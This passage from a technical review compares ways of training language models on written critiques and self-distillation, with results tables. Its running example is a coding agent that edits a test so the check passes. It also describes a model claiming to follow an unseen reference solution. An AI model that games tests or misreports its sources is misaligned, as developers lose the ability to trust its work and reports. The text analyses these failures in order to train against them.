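| MATH500 (DAPO) | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
| AIME24 (DAPO) | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.088 | 0.083 |
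| LitBench | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains are large on the puzzles but modest in mathematics. After training on DAPO, the two gains over single-attempt GRPO are about 11 and 20 problems out of 500 on MATH500, and less than one problem each on AIME24. Song and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the close resemblance between the puzzles' test and training questions.

Multi-turn GRPO is the most informative baseline because it had the same critic and the same chance to revise. Adding self-distillation raised first-attempt accuracy on Knights and Knaves from 0.352 to 0.802. This is good evidence that it matters whether training connects critiques and revisions to the first attempt.

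The comparison with single-attempt GRPO is harder to interpret, because the revision method also adds extra attempts and a critic with about 30 times as many parameters as the learner. Some of the gain may come from Qwen's knowledge passing to Llama. In one Shortest Path example, Llama's first answer is that no route exists, and the critique lists every cell on a valid route. The revision turns that list into moves, so training on it is close to training on a solution that Qwen wrote. The baselines didn't include Llama trained directly on Qwen's solutions, so the experiment can't separate the value of criticism from the value of a stronger model's help.

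Results were worse when the critiques were replaced with a bare statement of whether the attempt was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered. But a model can revise without a written critique. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), the model starts over after a fixed sentence stating that its answer is wrong, and later training builds the revising behaviour into its ordinary answers.

A critic can also be weaker than the model it criticizes. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B criticize Qwen3-8B's answers to 60 AIME problems. Alone, the small model solved 40.0 per cent of the problems and the large one 71.7 per cent. With the small model's critiques, the large one solved 75.0 per cent, or two more problems.

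In a second pair of models, a 3.8-billion-parameter critic helped a 14-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The chance that at least one of 16 answers was correct rose from 83.8 to 90.4 per cent. The gain disappeared when Jin and colleagues deliberately reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where such critiques existed, and the figure fell to 83.3 per cent. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the same change only reduced the figure from 90.8 to 88.0 per cent, compared with 77.8 per cent without critiques. Much of the IFEval gain may therefore come from having another try. These figures measure revisions made while the model could see the critiques, so they don't establish how much a model would retain after training with a weak critic.

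### Putting revisions into the GRPO group

A simpler alternative to self-distillation is to score first attempts and revisions against the average of one combined group, as Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*. If two of eight first attempts and all eight revisions pass, the shared average is 10/16, or 0.625. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each passing answer gets +0.375 and each failed one gets −0.625. The update treats the revisions as if the policy had produced them from the original request, so it too omits the correction for how they were actually produced.

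The method raised Qwen3-8B's average score on ten tasks that simulate human behaviour to 0.726, compared with 0.678 for GRPO. It did worse on two tasks, playing literary characters and reproducing students' mathematical mistakes. A language-model judge supplied both the reward and the feedback, so this version still needs scores even where no test can check the answer.

GOLF, which Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, uses revisions more selectively. The policy makes a group of N attempts, and each receives a score and a critique. A single prompt then combines all the failed attempts with their critiques, so that a revision can use a good idea from one and avoid the mistake in another. If the group's average score is below 1/N, which for pass/fail scores means that every attempt failed,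 a successful revision replaces one of the failed attempts.

In a group of eight, this changes the advantages from all zero to +0.875 for one answer and −0.125 for the other seven. Huang and colleagues keep importance weights for the inserted revision, but apply them token by token and replace each ratio u with u/(u + 0.1). Every weight then stays below 1, and tokens that were unlikely without the feedback get relatively more influence. The policy also trains on the revision task, so the revisions should improve as training continues.

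GOLF was reported to be about 2.2 times as sample-efficient as reward-only training on three tests of general chat and instruction following. On one of them, it matched the final result of a GRPO baseline after 80 training steps. The same Qwen3-235B judge supplied the rewards for both methods and the critiques for GOLF. Counting steps favors GOLF, however, because each of its steps also generates revisions. If it generates as many revisions as first attempts, and the baseline generates only first attempts, a 2.2-fold reduction in steps is only about a 1.1-fold reduction in sampled answers. On programming tasks, the reduction in steps was 1.5-fold.

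GOLF also improved final performance. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the starting model, it averaged 50.2 across six measures of open-ended tasks, compared with 40.9 for the best baseline, in which the model revised each answer using only its own critique. Almost half of that gain came from one measure, a win rate adjusted for answer length. With Qwen3-8B, GOLF beat the best baseline by only 2.2 points.

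Removing the critiques reduced performance by 18.9 per cent on open-ended tasks but by 4.9 per cent on mathematics, where removing the other failed attempts reduced it by 6.6 per cent. The mathematics critic had also seen the correct answers, which would not be available for unsolved problems. GOLF depends on scores throughout to identify failures, decide when to insert a revision, select which one to insert and set the advantages.

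### Learning from comments without revisions

In September 2025, Luo and colleagues introduced feedback-conditional policies, which do not require revised answers. The model learns to produce each original output given the request and the comment that output received. It can then learn what "You changed the test" describes from an output that edits the test, without learning to edit tests when the user asks for good work.

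The ideal result follows from Bayes' rule:

π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) × p(c | x, o).

The probability of an output, given a request and a comment, is proportional to how often the original model produces that output multiplied by how often the output receives that comment. Suppose the original model repairs the date parser in 25 per cent of its attempts, edits the test in 25 per cent and fails in the rest. If a reviewer writes "correct and clean" about 80 per cent of the repairs, 10 per cent of the test edits and none of the failures, asking for "correct and clean" work raises the share of repairs to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.025), or 89 per cent. The other 11 per cent are test edits that the reviewer mistook for correct work.

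After this first stage, the model responds to requests for praiseworthy work, receives comments on its new outputs and trains again. If an output receives criticism instead of praise, the model learns to associate it with that criticism.

In the main experiment, GPT-5-nano wrote both the comments and the scores, which controls for the source of the feedback. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, the method averaged 38.7 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 38.4 per cent, which is effectively a tie. Changing the number of updates after each round of sampling shifted the method's result by 3.4 points, more than ten times that difference.

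The model learned what the comments meant. On MATH500 it scored 68.5 per cent when the prompt contained a positive comment and 17.1 per cent when it contained one describing an incoherent answer. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained to respond to critiques may follow them even when the critiques are wrong, and the 51-point difference here shows how strongly a comment can affect a model's answers.

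Luo and colleagues describe the method as working without scalar rewards. Its updates don't use any, but scores help to prepare the data. The first stage discards problems that the model always solves or always fails, then selects one correct and one incorrect answer to each remaining problem for comment. The positive comments used in the second stage come from a pool built with GPT-5-nano's scores. When the pool included comments praising concise answers, the outputs became steadily shorter and training became unstable, so the researchers had to remove comments about length.

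## Using feedback to grade every token of an attempt

Training on revisions requires the model to write a second attempt before it can learn from a correction. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which needs no second attempt. The model recomputes the probability of each token in its original attempt with the feedback in its context, and the change in each token's probability is that token's grade.

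### How SDPO works

One training step has four stages:

1. The policy makes several attempts at a request x.
2. Each attempt y receives feedback f, such as an error message, a failed test or a judge's comment.
3. The same model receives the request and the feedback, followed by the original attempt. It writes nothing new. It only computes how probable each token of y would have been if the feedback had been there from the start.
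4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards its probabilities with the feedback.

Hübotter and colleagues call the model that sees the feedback the "self-teacher" and the one that doesn't the "student". The two have the same or nearly the same weights. The third stage is much faster than writing a new attempt because the model can process all the existing tokens in parallel.

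The loss is

L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t) ),

where y_<t is the attempt up to token t and the dot stands for every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), is zero when two distributions match and grows as they move apart. The teacher's probabilities stay fixed during the update. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

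The gradient of this loss has the same form as an ordinary reinforcement learning update in which each possible next token v has its own advantage:

Aₜ(v) = log [ π(v | x, f, y_<t) / π(v | x, y_<t) ].

Suppose the coding agent is about to open a file. Without feedback, it opens the test file with probability 0.6 and the parser with probability 0.2. With "You changed the test; restore it and fix the parser" in its context, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8. The token that names the test file gets an advantage of log(0.1/0.6) = −1.79, and the token that names the parser gets log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, even though the agent never wrote it. GRPO gives an advantage only to the tokens the agent wrote, and it is the same for all of them.

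Hübotter and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B answers with `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." When the model re-evaluates its answer with this feedback, most of the token probabilities barely change. The large changes are at the end of the range, where the code needs correcting, even though the feedback contains no code and doesn't identify the location of the problem.

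A difficulty arises when the feedback adds a preference that was not in the request, as it does in this example. Most people would expect "all numbers from 1 to n" to include n, but training on the feedback teaches the student to leave out n when nobody has asked it to.

SDPO can also use successful attempts as feedback. If one attempt in a group passes, SDPO gives it to the self-teacher as a "correct solution" for re-evaluating the failed ones. A successful attempt serves as its own correct solution. In the date-parser group, the only passing attempt is the one that edited the test. If an automatic check decides which attempts pass, SDPO would present that edit as the correct solution for the three honest repairs. For the monitor's correction to take effect, a developer would have to stop the passing mark from overriding it.

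The self-teacher also needs to change slowly. On programming problems, a teacher that copied the student's weights at every step reached a best accuracy of 36.1 per cent before training diverged. A frozen teacher reached 48.8 per cent, and one that changed more slowly than the student reached about 50 per cent.

### Where it beat GRPO

The main test used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 competitive programming problems. Starting from Qwen3-8B, SDPO reached 48.8 per cent accuracy and GRPO 41.2 per cent. SDPO needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final accuracy. The feedback was error messages and failed test cases, plus a successful attempt from the same group if there was one, so nobody wrote any corrections. Feedback during training came from a random half of the tests used for the final evaluation, and the problems appear to be the same in training and evaluation. The result therefore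 measures how well each method learned these problems more than how well it would perform on new ones.

When Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's grades into a single number per attempt, the method still beat GRPO, but by less than when each token had its own grade. The gain therefore seems to come from both the information in the feedback and the separate grading of tokens. The researchers also trained a model to imitate the self-teacher's successful revisions, much as in the previous section. That model reached 42.7 per cent, and its training needed twice as many generations per step as SDPO.

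When every attempt fails, the scores are tied and GRPO gets no update, but SDPO can still learn. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on nine problems that the untrained model had less than a 3 per cent chance of solving in 64 attempts, training on one problem at a time. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2 per cent of runs, compared with 41.5 per cent for independent sampling and 35.6 per cent for a conversation that kept the feedback in context. The self-teacher could rarely solve these problems at first, so it can give useful grades without knowing the answer. However, Hübotter and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of the three methods had solved.

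The results were more mixed on science questions and tool use. The table shows accuracy after five hours of training.

| Task | Qwen3-8B: GRPO | Qwen3-8B: SDPO | Olmo3-7B: GRPO | Olmo3-7B: SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

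GRPO beat SDPO in three of the ten comparisons, including both in biology. In all of these runs, SDPO's feedback was a successful attempt from the same group, with no comment on what had gone wrong, so the runs test token-by-token grading but provide little evidence about written feedback.

At least one of GRPO's wins over SDPO looks fragile. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) reran SDPO for *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, and it scored 63.6 on biology with Qwen3-8B, above GRPO's 59.9. With Olmo3 it scored 52.9, still below GRPO.

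The method also depends on a model that can interpret feedback. SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B and only slightly better on the smallest Qwen3 models. Adding the two methods' advantages, with a weight of 0.9 on GRPO's, helped a 0.6-billion-parameter model but slightly hurt an 8-billion-parameter one.

### When the student refers to something it cannot see

The self-teacher grades each token using privileged information that the student never sees. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Distilled RLVR* that a student can start to behave as if it had seen this information. One trained model, working on a question about sample means, wrote that "the reference solution says 'No', which contradicts my calculation," although its prompt contained no reference solution. Such remarks became more frequent over 100 training steps, while validation accuracy peaked within the first 10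 to 20 steps and then fell. A coding agent with the same fault might claim that a reviewer had asked it to restore a test when no reviewer had said anything.

The teacher in this experiment received complete worked solutions, not written corrections. A model with 235 billion parameters wrote the solutions, which were checked for correctness. The method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), uses the same loop as SDPO but replaces the feedback with a solution. Yang and colleagues also ran SDPO, using a successful earlier attempt as the feedback. SDPO averaged 52.7 per cent on five tests of reasoning about images, compared with 53.9 for GRPO and 51.5 for the untrained model. They report counts of leaked references only for OPSD and two variants, so the experiment doesn't show how often short corrections leak. OPSD and SDPO also ran at ten times GRPO's learning rate, following their original settings,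 which may have contributed to the early peak.

Yang and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the OPSD loss into two parts:

loss = loss against the average teacher + I(Yₜ; R | X, Y_<t).

The student can't reduce the last term, which is the mutual information between the next token and the privileged information R, given everything in the student's context.

Suppose half of users want n included in the Python function and half don't. The teacher, which is given each user's comment, assigns "+ 1" a probability of 0.9 for the first half and 0.1 for the second. The student is given only the request, so the best probability it can assign is 0.5. More training can't reduce the average gap between them at this token below 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the student could predict the comment from the request, the gap would be zero.

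This proves that the loss has a floor, but it doesn't prove that the student will invent a reference solution. Yang and colleagues' derivation shows that the gradient averaged over all the privileged information is correct. But they argue that because training uses one example at a time, the leftover gradients from individual examples add up to a harmful drift once the student has learned what it can. The theory fits the early peak, but the evidence that the model leaks privileged information comes from the experiment.

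RLVR with Self-Distillation (RLSD) builds on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), such as test results. The reward determines whether training raises or lowers the probability of an attempt's tokens, and the teacher determines only by how much. For example, if a failed repair has a GRPO advantage of −0.25, every token starts with that advantage. A token whose probability falls from 0.6 to 0.1 once the teacher sees the answer would have its advantage multiplied by six. RLSD caps the change at 20 per cent, so the advantage becomes −0.30. A token that the answer strongly supports gets −0.20.

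RLSD averaged 56.2 per cent on the same five tests, 2.3 points above GRPO, and its teacher saw only the final answer. The adjustment started at half strength and fell to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps, so the remaining 150 steps were plain GRPO. Because the reward sets the direction of every update, RLSD also brings back GRPO's problems with tied scores and with attempts that pass by editing the tests.

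### A better teacher can still make the student worse

Another problem arises even when the feedback is helpful. Agrawal and colleagues proved in June 2026 that a small step towards the teacher under SDPO's loss can lower the student's reward, even if the teacher earns more reward than the student on average.

Their example has three possible outputs: excellent, mediocre and bad. The table puts illustrative numbers on it.

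| Output | Reward | Student | Teacher | A tenth of the way, SDPO's loss | A tenth of the way, DistIL's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 1% | 50% | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 59% | 10% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Bad | 0 | 40% | 40% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| Average reward | | 0.305 | 0.550 | 0.288 | 0.330 |

In the idealized setting of the proof, small steps on SDPO's loss follow a geometric average of the student's and teacher's probabilities, rescaled to add up to 100 per cent. The mediocre output loses probability because the student produces it far more often than the teacher does. Rescaling then moves most of that probability to the bad output, because the excellent one is still so rare. The bad output gains even though the student and teacher give it the same probability.

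More generally, a small training step raises reward only if the outputs that the student produces more often than the teacher tend to be poor. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative that Hübotter and colleagues use for stability, doesn't guarantee improvement either.

The damage in this example is temporary. If the student kept moving towards the same teacher, its reward would return to 0.305 about two-thirds of the way there and eventually reach 0.550. But in real training the teacher changes with every piece of feedback and often with the student's weights, so the student may never get that far.

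SDPO also grades each token only by the disagreement at that position. If opening the test file leads to ten bad edits, SDPO penalizes the edits but may not penalize the decision to open the file. Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step task in which a policy trained with this shortcut gets a reward of 1/3, while one trained with the full gradient gets 2/5.

Their alternative, DistIL, minimizes the cross-entropy −Σ π_T log π_S, where π_T is the teacher's distribution and π_S the student's. Small idealized steps on this loss follow the ordinary average of the two distributions, as in the last column of the table. DistIL also includes later disagreement between teacher and student in each token's grade. Samples from the teacher are enough to estimate the loss, so the teacher can be a person or a model whose probabilities aren't available.

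A small enough step is guaranteed to improve reward if the teacher is better on average, the policy can represent a move towards the teacher, and the distribution of partial attempts stays fixed during the step. The algorithm used in practice makes approximate updates and averages the later disagreement over the length of the attempt, so the proof covers a simplified version of it.

The experiments favour DistIL, mostly by a few points. With Qwen3-8B it averaged 76.1 per cent on four science subjects after five hours, against 73.0 for SDPO and 71.1 for GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, DistIL scored 48.2, SDPO 46.7 and GRPO 40.5. Agrawal and colleagues also trained on 738 mathematics problems chosen because a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed all 512 attempts at each. The model learned nothing from them with GRPO. DistIL, whose teacher saw the correct solutions, raised the model's score on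 AIME25, a competition exam, from 50.3 to 55.3.

DistIL does not address the privileged-information floor, because its loss also trains the student to match a teacher that has more information. In the mathematics experiment, Agrawal and colleagues report the best checkpoint from the first 100 steps, so a decline after an early peak would not appear in their results.

### Which failures keep appearing

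Robert and Qader reviewed this research in *One Symptom, Three Levers* (August 2026). They counted more than two hundred papers on self-distillation with privileged information and focused on mathematical reasoning. They did not run new experiments.

The failure with the broadest support is a loss of exploratory reasoning. A teacher that has seen the solution gives low scores to words such as "wait" and "maybe", so the student stops using them. But the student doesn't have the solution and still needs to hesitate and try alternatives. Robert and Qader cite three studies that reach this conclusion in different ways. In one, privileged information lowered the accuracy of five reasoning models by up to 17 per cent in relative terms, but helped models trained only to follow instructions.

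This casts some doubt on one of SDPO's apparent strengths, its shorter answers. Hübotter and colleagues found that they were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, and more accurate. On one chemistry question, the model trained with GRPO repeated itself for 5,549 tokens and chose the wrong answer, while the one trained with SDPO chose the right answer in 764. Cutting that kind of repetition is an improvement, but on harder or less familiar problems, the same pressure could remove reasoning that the model needs.

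Self-distillation can also narrow the range of solutions a model finds. In another study in the review, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single attempt from 71.9 to 73.4 per cent but lowered its chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts from 83.6 to 78.5 per cent. Token entropy, the randomness in the model's choice of tokens, did not fall as it usually does when this happens, so a developer who checked only entropy and average accuracy would have missed the problem.

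Studies disagree on whether SDPO or GRPO causes more forgetting. Hübotter and colleagues tested their coding models on other tasks, where the average score fell from 43.5 before training to 42.4 after SDPO and 41.8 after GRPO. Another study in the review trained models on a sequence of tasks and found that SDPO forgot more than GRPO and could collapse. Robert and Qader treat the disagreement as unresolved because one experiment used a single task and the other used several.

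Their advice on using self-distillation in production is "No, not naively." They argue that privileged information helps only when the student could have inferred it without help, and they list this among the established results. Calling it established seems too strong, since they also note that no study has compared all the main kinds of information under one protocol. Most of the papers they cite were less than six months old and used a single family of fairly small models.

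Execution errors pass Robert and Qader's test, since a good programmer can often foresee a division by zero. Subjective comments may be harder to anticipate. Sun and colleagues tried SDPO with comments written by a language-model judge on Sotopia, a set of simulated social situations such as haggling over a price. Performance collapsed on most measures, except for keeping secrets. Adding GRPO's reward helped, but the combination still did worse than their own method, which trains on revisions. This is one of the few tests of SDPO with written criticism, and it covers only one benchmark.

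### Correcting one turn of a long task

Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses a more limited form of self-distillation in a commercial coding agent. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes attempts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, it gets an error, carries on and may still finish the task, so the mistake hardly affects the final reward.

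Cursor inserts a short hint just before the mistake, such as a reminder of the available tools. The hint lowers the probability of the wrong tool and raises that of a valid one. Training then moves the student towards those probabilities for that turn only, while the usual reward still applies to the whole attempt. In the date-parser example, the hint "Do not edit the tests" would go just before the agent opened the test file and would not affect the correct steps before it.

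The design avoids some of the problems above because training still relies on the reward, the hint affects only a small part of the attempt, and the agent could probably have found the list of tools itself. Cursor has not published a comparison of training with and without the hints, so it isn't clear how much they contributed.

### Coaching when no answer can be checked

Open-ended writing produces no error message to show the teacher, so in *LLM-as-a-Coach*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) have a language model write general advice instead of a grade. This coach reads a response alongside a rubric for that request. In their example, a chapter for a Moroccan travel guide overuses the word "amazing", so the coach advises varying the descriptions and adding concrete sensory details. A copy of the policy sees the advice and grades the response token by token, and the student learns to match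 that copy.

The comparison with scores is unusually well controlled. The same model, using the same rubrics, either wrote the advice or scored each response from 1 to 10 for GRPO, and both methods used the same prompts and number of responses. The table shows the results when the coach or judge was the original version of the policy being trained.

| Training | WildChat | AlpacaEval | WildBench | ArenaHard | Creative writing |
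|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 78.1 | 34.5 | 17.6 | 29.1 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, scores | 79.2 | 37.3 | 18.4 | 30.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, advice | 80.0 | 40.0 | 21.8 | 31.0 | 76.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, untrained | 75.7 | 43.6 | 39.0 | 21.8 | 78.7 |
| Olmo3-7B, scores | 76.0 | 45.9 | 42.1 | 23.3 | 78.8 |
| Olmo3-7B, advice | 77.1 | 50.8 | 47.5 | 26.2 | 78.8 |

Training prompts came from the same collection as the WildChat test, and the other four tests were new to both methods. Advice did better than scores in nine of the ten comparisons and tied in the other. With GPT-4o as coach and judge, advice again did better in nine of ten, while scores did better on AlpacaEval with Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o also wrote the rubrics and graded every test, so the results partly measure how closely each policy matched GPT-4o's preferences. Ye and colleagues report the same trends with a stronger evaluator.

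An experiment with a smaller model suggests that most of the gain came from showing the teacher the rubric, not from comments on individual responses. Training with scores raised Qwen3-1.7B from 64.8 to 67.7 on WildChat. Showing the teacher only the rubric raised it to 68.1, and the coach's advice raised it to 68.6, so the rubric alone accounted for 3.3 of the 3.8 points. Advice had a clearer benefit on the instruction-following test IFEval, where the model scored 68.8 after training with advice and 65.6 with the rubric alone.

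Updating the teacher during training brought back forgetting. When Ye and colleagues replaced the teacher with the latest student after each pass through the data, Qwen3-8B's WildChat score rose from 80.0 to 80.7, but its IFEval score fell from 83.1 to 74.9. Mixing in general prompts without advice raised the IFEval score to 79.9.

Coaches can improve with training too. *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026) trains a coach on mathematics problems, rewarding it based on whether the policy's next answer is correct. The trained coach also gave more useful advice on harder mathematics, text-based games and IFEval. The policy had the advice in view for every scored answer, so the results don't show how much it would retain after training on that advice.

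## Deciding what a correction says, how long it is and when it comes

A monitor that spots a mistake can write "incorrect", point to the faulty step, give a hint, go through the whole attempt, or provide a full solution. In experiments, it generally works better to explain the mistake than just to say there is one, and to follow the agent's own work than to give it someone else's solution.

### From "incorrect" to an explanation

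Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a bare verdict, either "Your previous answer was incorrect" or the same sentence with "correct". Critiques generally beat these verdicts on Knights and Knaves and MATH500, both with self-distillation and with multi-turn GRPO. The exception was first attempts at Knights and Knaves under multi-turn GRPO, where the two did about equally well because that method transfers little from any kind of feedback to first attempts.

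Zhang and colleagues had found that step-by-step critiques helped a model correct far more of its persistent failures than a bare "incorrect" did. They then used the same three kinds of comment in a training method called Critique-GRPO. When every first attempt at a question fails, the model reads a comment and revises its attempts. GRPO then trains the model on the first attempts and a few of the revisions together. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, with no feedback at test time.

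| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| Scores only | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Scores and "incorrect" | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Scores, "incorrect" and the right answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Scores and a step-by-step critique | 47.1 | 68.3 |

After training, critiques beat bare verdicts by only 2.5 points on one model and 2.2 on the other. The word "incorrect" alone produced more than 40 per cent of the improvement over scores, probably because the model also got a second attempt and training favoured the revisions that succeeded.

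Even the 2.5-point gap is fragile. Almost three-quarters of it comes from five problems on two small exams, three of the 40 on AMC 2023 and two of the 30 on AIME 2024. The source of the reward also changed, from a check against the correct answer when the comment was a bare verdict to the critic's own verdict when the critic wrote a critique.

Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time, starting from the 42.7 per cent that Qwen2.5-7B reached with scores. Training on one randomly chosen revision added 0.6 points, and preferring correct revisions added 0.7. The largest gain, 3.1 points, came from giving extra weight to tokens the model would rarely have produced unaided. A developer who improves the comments but trains carelessly on the revisions may therefore see little benefit.

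The critic didn't have to be large. The learner that scored 47.1 per cent in the table with critiques from GPT-4o scored 48.0 with critiques from DeepCritic-7B, a small model trained to criticize mathematics. Qwen3-8B scored 68.1 per cent by criticizing itself, almost exactly the same as with an outside critic.

### Error messages, hints and full solutions

SDPO's developers varied what the self-teacher saw while it graded programs for LiveCodeBench. Before training, the model solved 27.9 per cent of the problems.

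| What the self-teacher saw | Self-teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| A successful attempt from the same group | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, and the student's original attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

Adding the error output to a successful attempt barely changed how well the self-teacher solved the problems, but it improved the student by 5.7 points. How much a comment immediately improves a model's answers is therefore a poor guide to how much the model will learn from it. With error output alone, the student scored slightly below the 41.2 per cent that GRPO reached with a third more training steps.

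Showing the self-teacher the student's original attempt made it more likely to run into the same error in its own answer. This happened 30 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent when it hadn't seen the attempt.

The best numbers on hints come from a comparison by Yu and colleagues, which Robert and Qader summarize. A strong model taught a weaker one, and the comparison varied the extra information given to the teacher. On C-Eval, a Chinese-language exam benchmark, the weaker model scored 63.0 when the teacher was given no extra information, 59.5 when the teacher was given the final answer, and 71.3 when the teacher was given hints that outlined each step without working it out. The ranking may not carry over to self-distillation, because the teacher here was a different, stronger model.

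The best amount of help also depends on how many tokens the model can use to reason. According to Robert and Qader, Kaur and colleagues found that complete worked solutions helped most when the model had to answer briefly. With a larger token budget, the effect reversed, and giving only the final answer changed the model's performance little.

### Following the agent's own steps

In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared a worked reference solution with a critique that followed the learner's own reasoning. The learner was Qwen3-1.7B. A much larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote each critique by copying the learner's correct steps, replacing the first wrong one, and continuing to the answer in the learner's style. The self-teacher used either the reference solution or the critique to grade every token. For comparison, another copy of the learner trained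 on GRPO's scores alone.

The test had 30 problems, and each trained model answered every problem 12 times.

| Training signal | Correct answers, of 360 | Problems where the most common answer was right, of 30 | Problems solved at least once, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores (GRPO) | 71 | 8 | 23 |
| Reference solution | 110 | 13 | 26 |
| Aligned critique | 129 | 17 | 27 |

Training with the critique produced 5.27 percentage points more correct answers than training with the reference solution and 16.11 more than GRPO, the figures that Robert and Qader quote. Both are less certain than two decimal places suggest. Kara and Ersoy reported each method's best checkpoint separately for each measure, and they chose it on the same 30 problems. They also trained on problems that the learner usually failed, where they expected self-distillation to have the greatest advantage over scores. GRPO had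 neither a critic nor worked solutions, so the 16-point gap can't be attributed to verbal feedback alone.

The 5-point gap is a fairer comparison, since the critic had access to the reference solution when it wrote its critiques. But these critiques weren't short. Each critique of a wrong attempt ended with a complete solution, which differed from the reference by following the learner's approach.

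Plots of the token grades suggest why this helped. When the self-teacher was given the reference solution, it gave low grades throughout an entirely correct attempt because the reference used different notation and a different approach. When it was given the aligned critique, it gave higher grades to correct steps and much lower grades to the tokens after an error.

The effect depended on which parts of the attempt the critic repeated. If the critic quoted the faulty step before correcting it, the self-teacher tended to approve that step. When the critic wrote only "This step is correct" and repeated nothing, the self-teacher drifted towards other phrasings and marked down correct work. Kara and Ersoy hypothesize, based on a handful of examples, that language models tend to continue a passage the way similar text earlier in the context continued. Copying the good steps and leaving out the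 bad one would make use of this tendency.

This finding suggests a problem with short corrections. "You changed the test; restore it and fix the parser" repeats none of the agent's good steps, so a self-teacher that reads it might give some of those steps lower grades. In the earlier example, however, "Don't include n" barely changed most of the grades. The difference may be that a one-line Python function leaves much less room for rephrasing than a page of algebra.

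*SAPD* (2026) tests alignment in another way, by dividing a reference solution into steps and giving the teacher only the part that matches the step it is grading. This worked better than giving the teacher the whole solution. It also worked better than shuffling the parts, which kept the total amount of guidance the same but broke the match between guidance and step.

### Does a correction need to be short?

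No study appears to have varied only the length of a correction. A step-by-step critique is longer than "incorrect", but it also contains more information. Robert and Qader describe an experiment that varied how much of a reference solution the teacher saw. Showing the whole solution was not reliably best, but cutting a solution in half removes content as well as words. A proper test would convey the same facts in ten words and in fifty, with the same critic, timing and number of attempts.

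The case for short corrections is therefore inferred. A short comment contains fewer claims that could be wrong. If each claim is right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a comment with two claims is entirely right about 90 per cent of the time and one with ten claims about 60 per cent. A short comment also reveals less of the solution, which matters if the agent is to learn to find it unaided. However, the comments that did best in Critique-GRPO and in Kara and Ersoy's experiment were long.

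The date-parser correction could take any of these forms:

| Length | Correction |
|---|---|
| 4 words | "You changed the test." |
| 10 words | "You changed the test; restore it and fix the parser." |
| 47 words | "Reading the failing test was right. Changing its expected date from 3 March to 3 February was not, because it hid the bug. Restore 3 March. The parser counts months from zero, so add one after looking up the month's name, then run the original test again." |

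The four-word version identifies the error but not what to do next, so an agent might respond by deleting the test. The ten-word version rules out deleting the test but still leaves the agent to find the bug. The longest version nearly guarantees a repair if the monitor has diagnosed the bug correctly, but if the diagnosis is wrong, the agent may add 1 to a month that was already right.

A sensible default is to start with the ten-word version of a correction and add detail only if the next attempt fails. The case for the long version is stronger with token-by-token grading, because that version includes what the agent did well.

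### Training a critic to judge each step

On a long task, a comment at the end may come dozens of actions after the mistake. Two methods train a critic to comment on individual steps, and both improve the critic during training.

STRIDE comes from Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind Critique-GRPO. It trains a generator, which solves problems, and a verifier, which criticizes the solutions. Training cycles through three phases, in a ratio of 9 to 3 to 1:

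1. The generator trains with GRPO on whether its final answers are correct.
2. The verifier comments on each step of a solution and predicts whether the final answer is correct. Only the prediction earns a reward.
3. The generator returns to solutions that failed and that the verifier judged wrong. If the first fault was in step 5, the generator restarts from each of steps 1 to 5. At step 5 it sees the verifier's explanation, and at the earlier steps the prompt encourages it to look for another route. The reward again depends only on the final answer.

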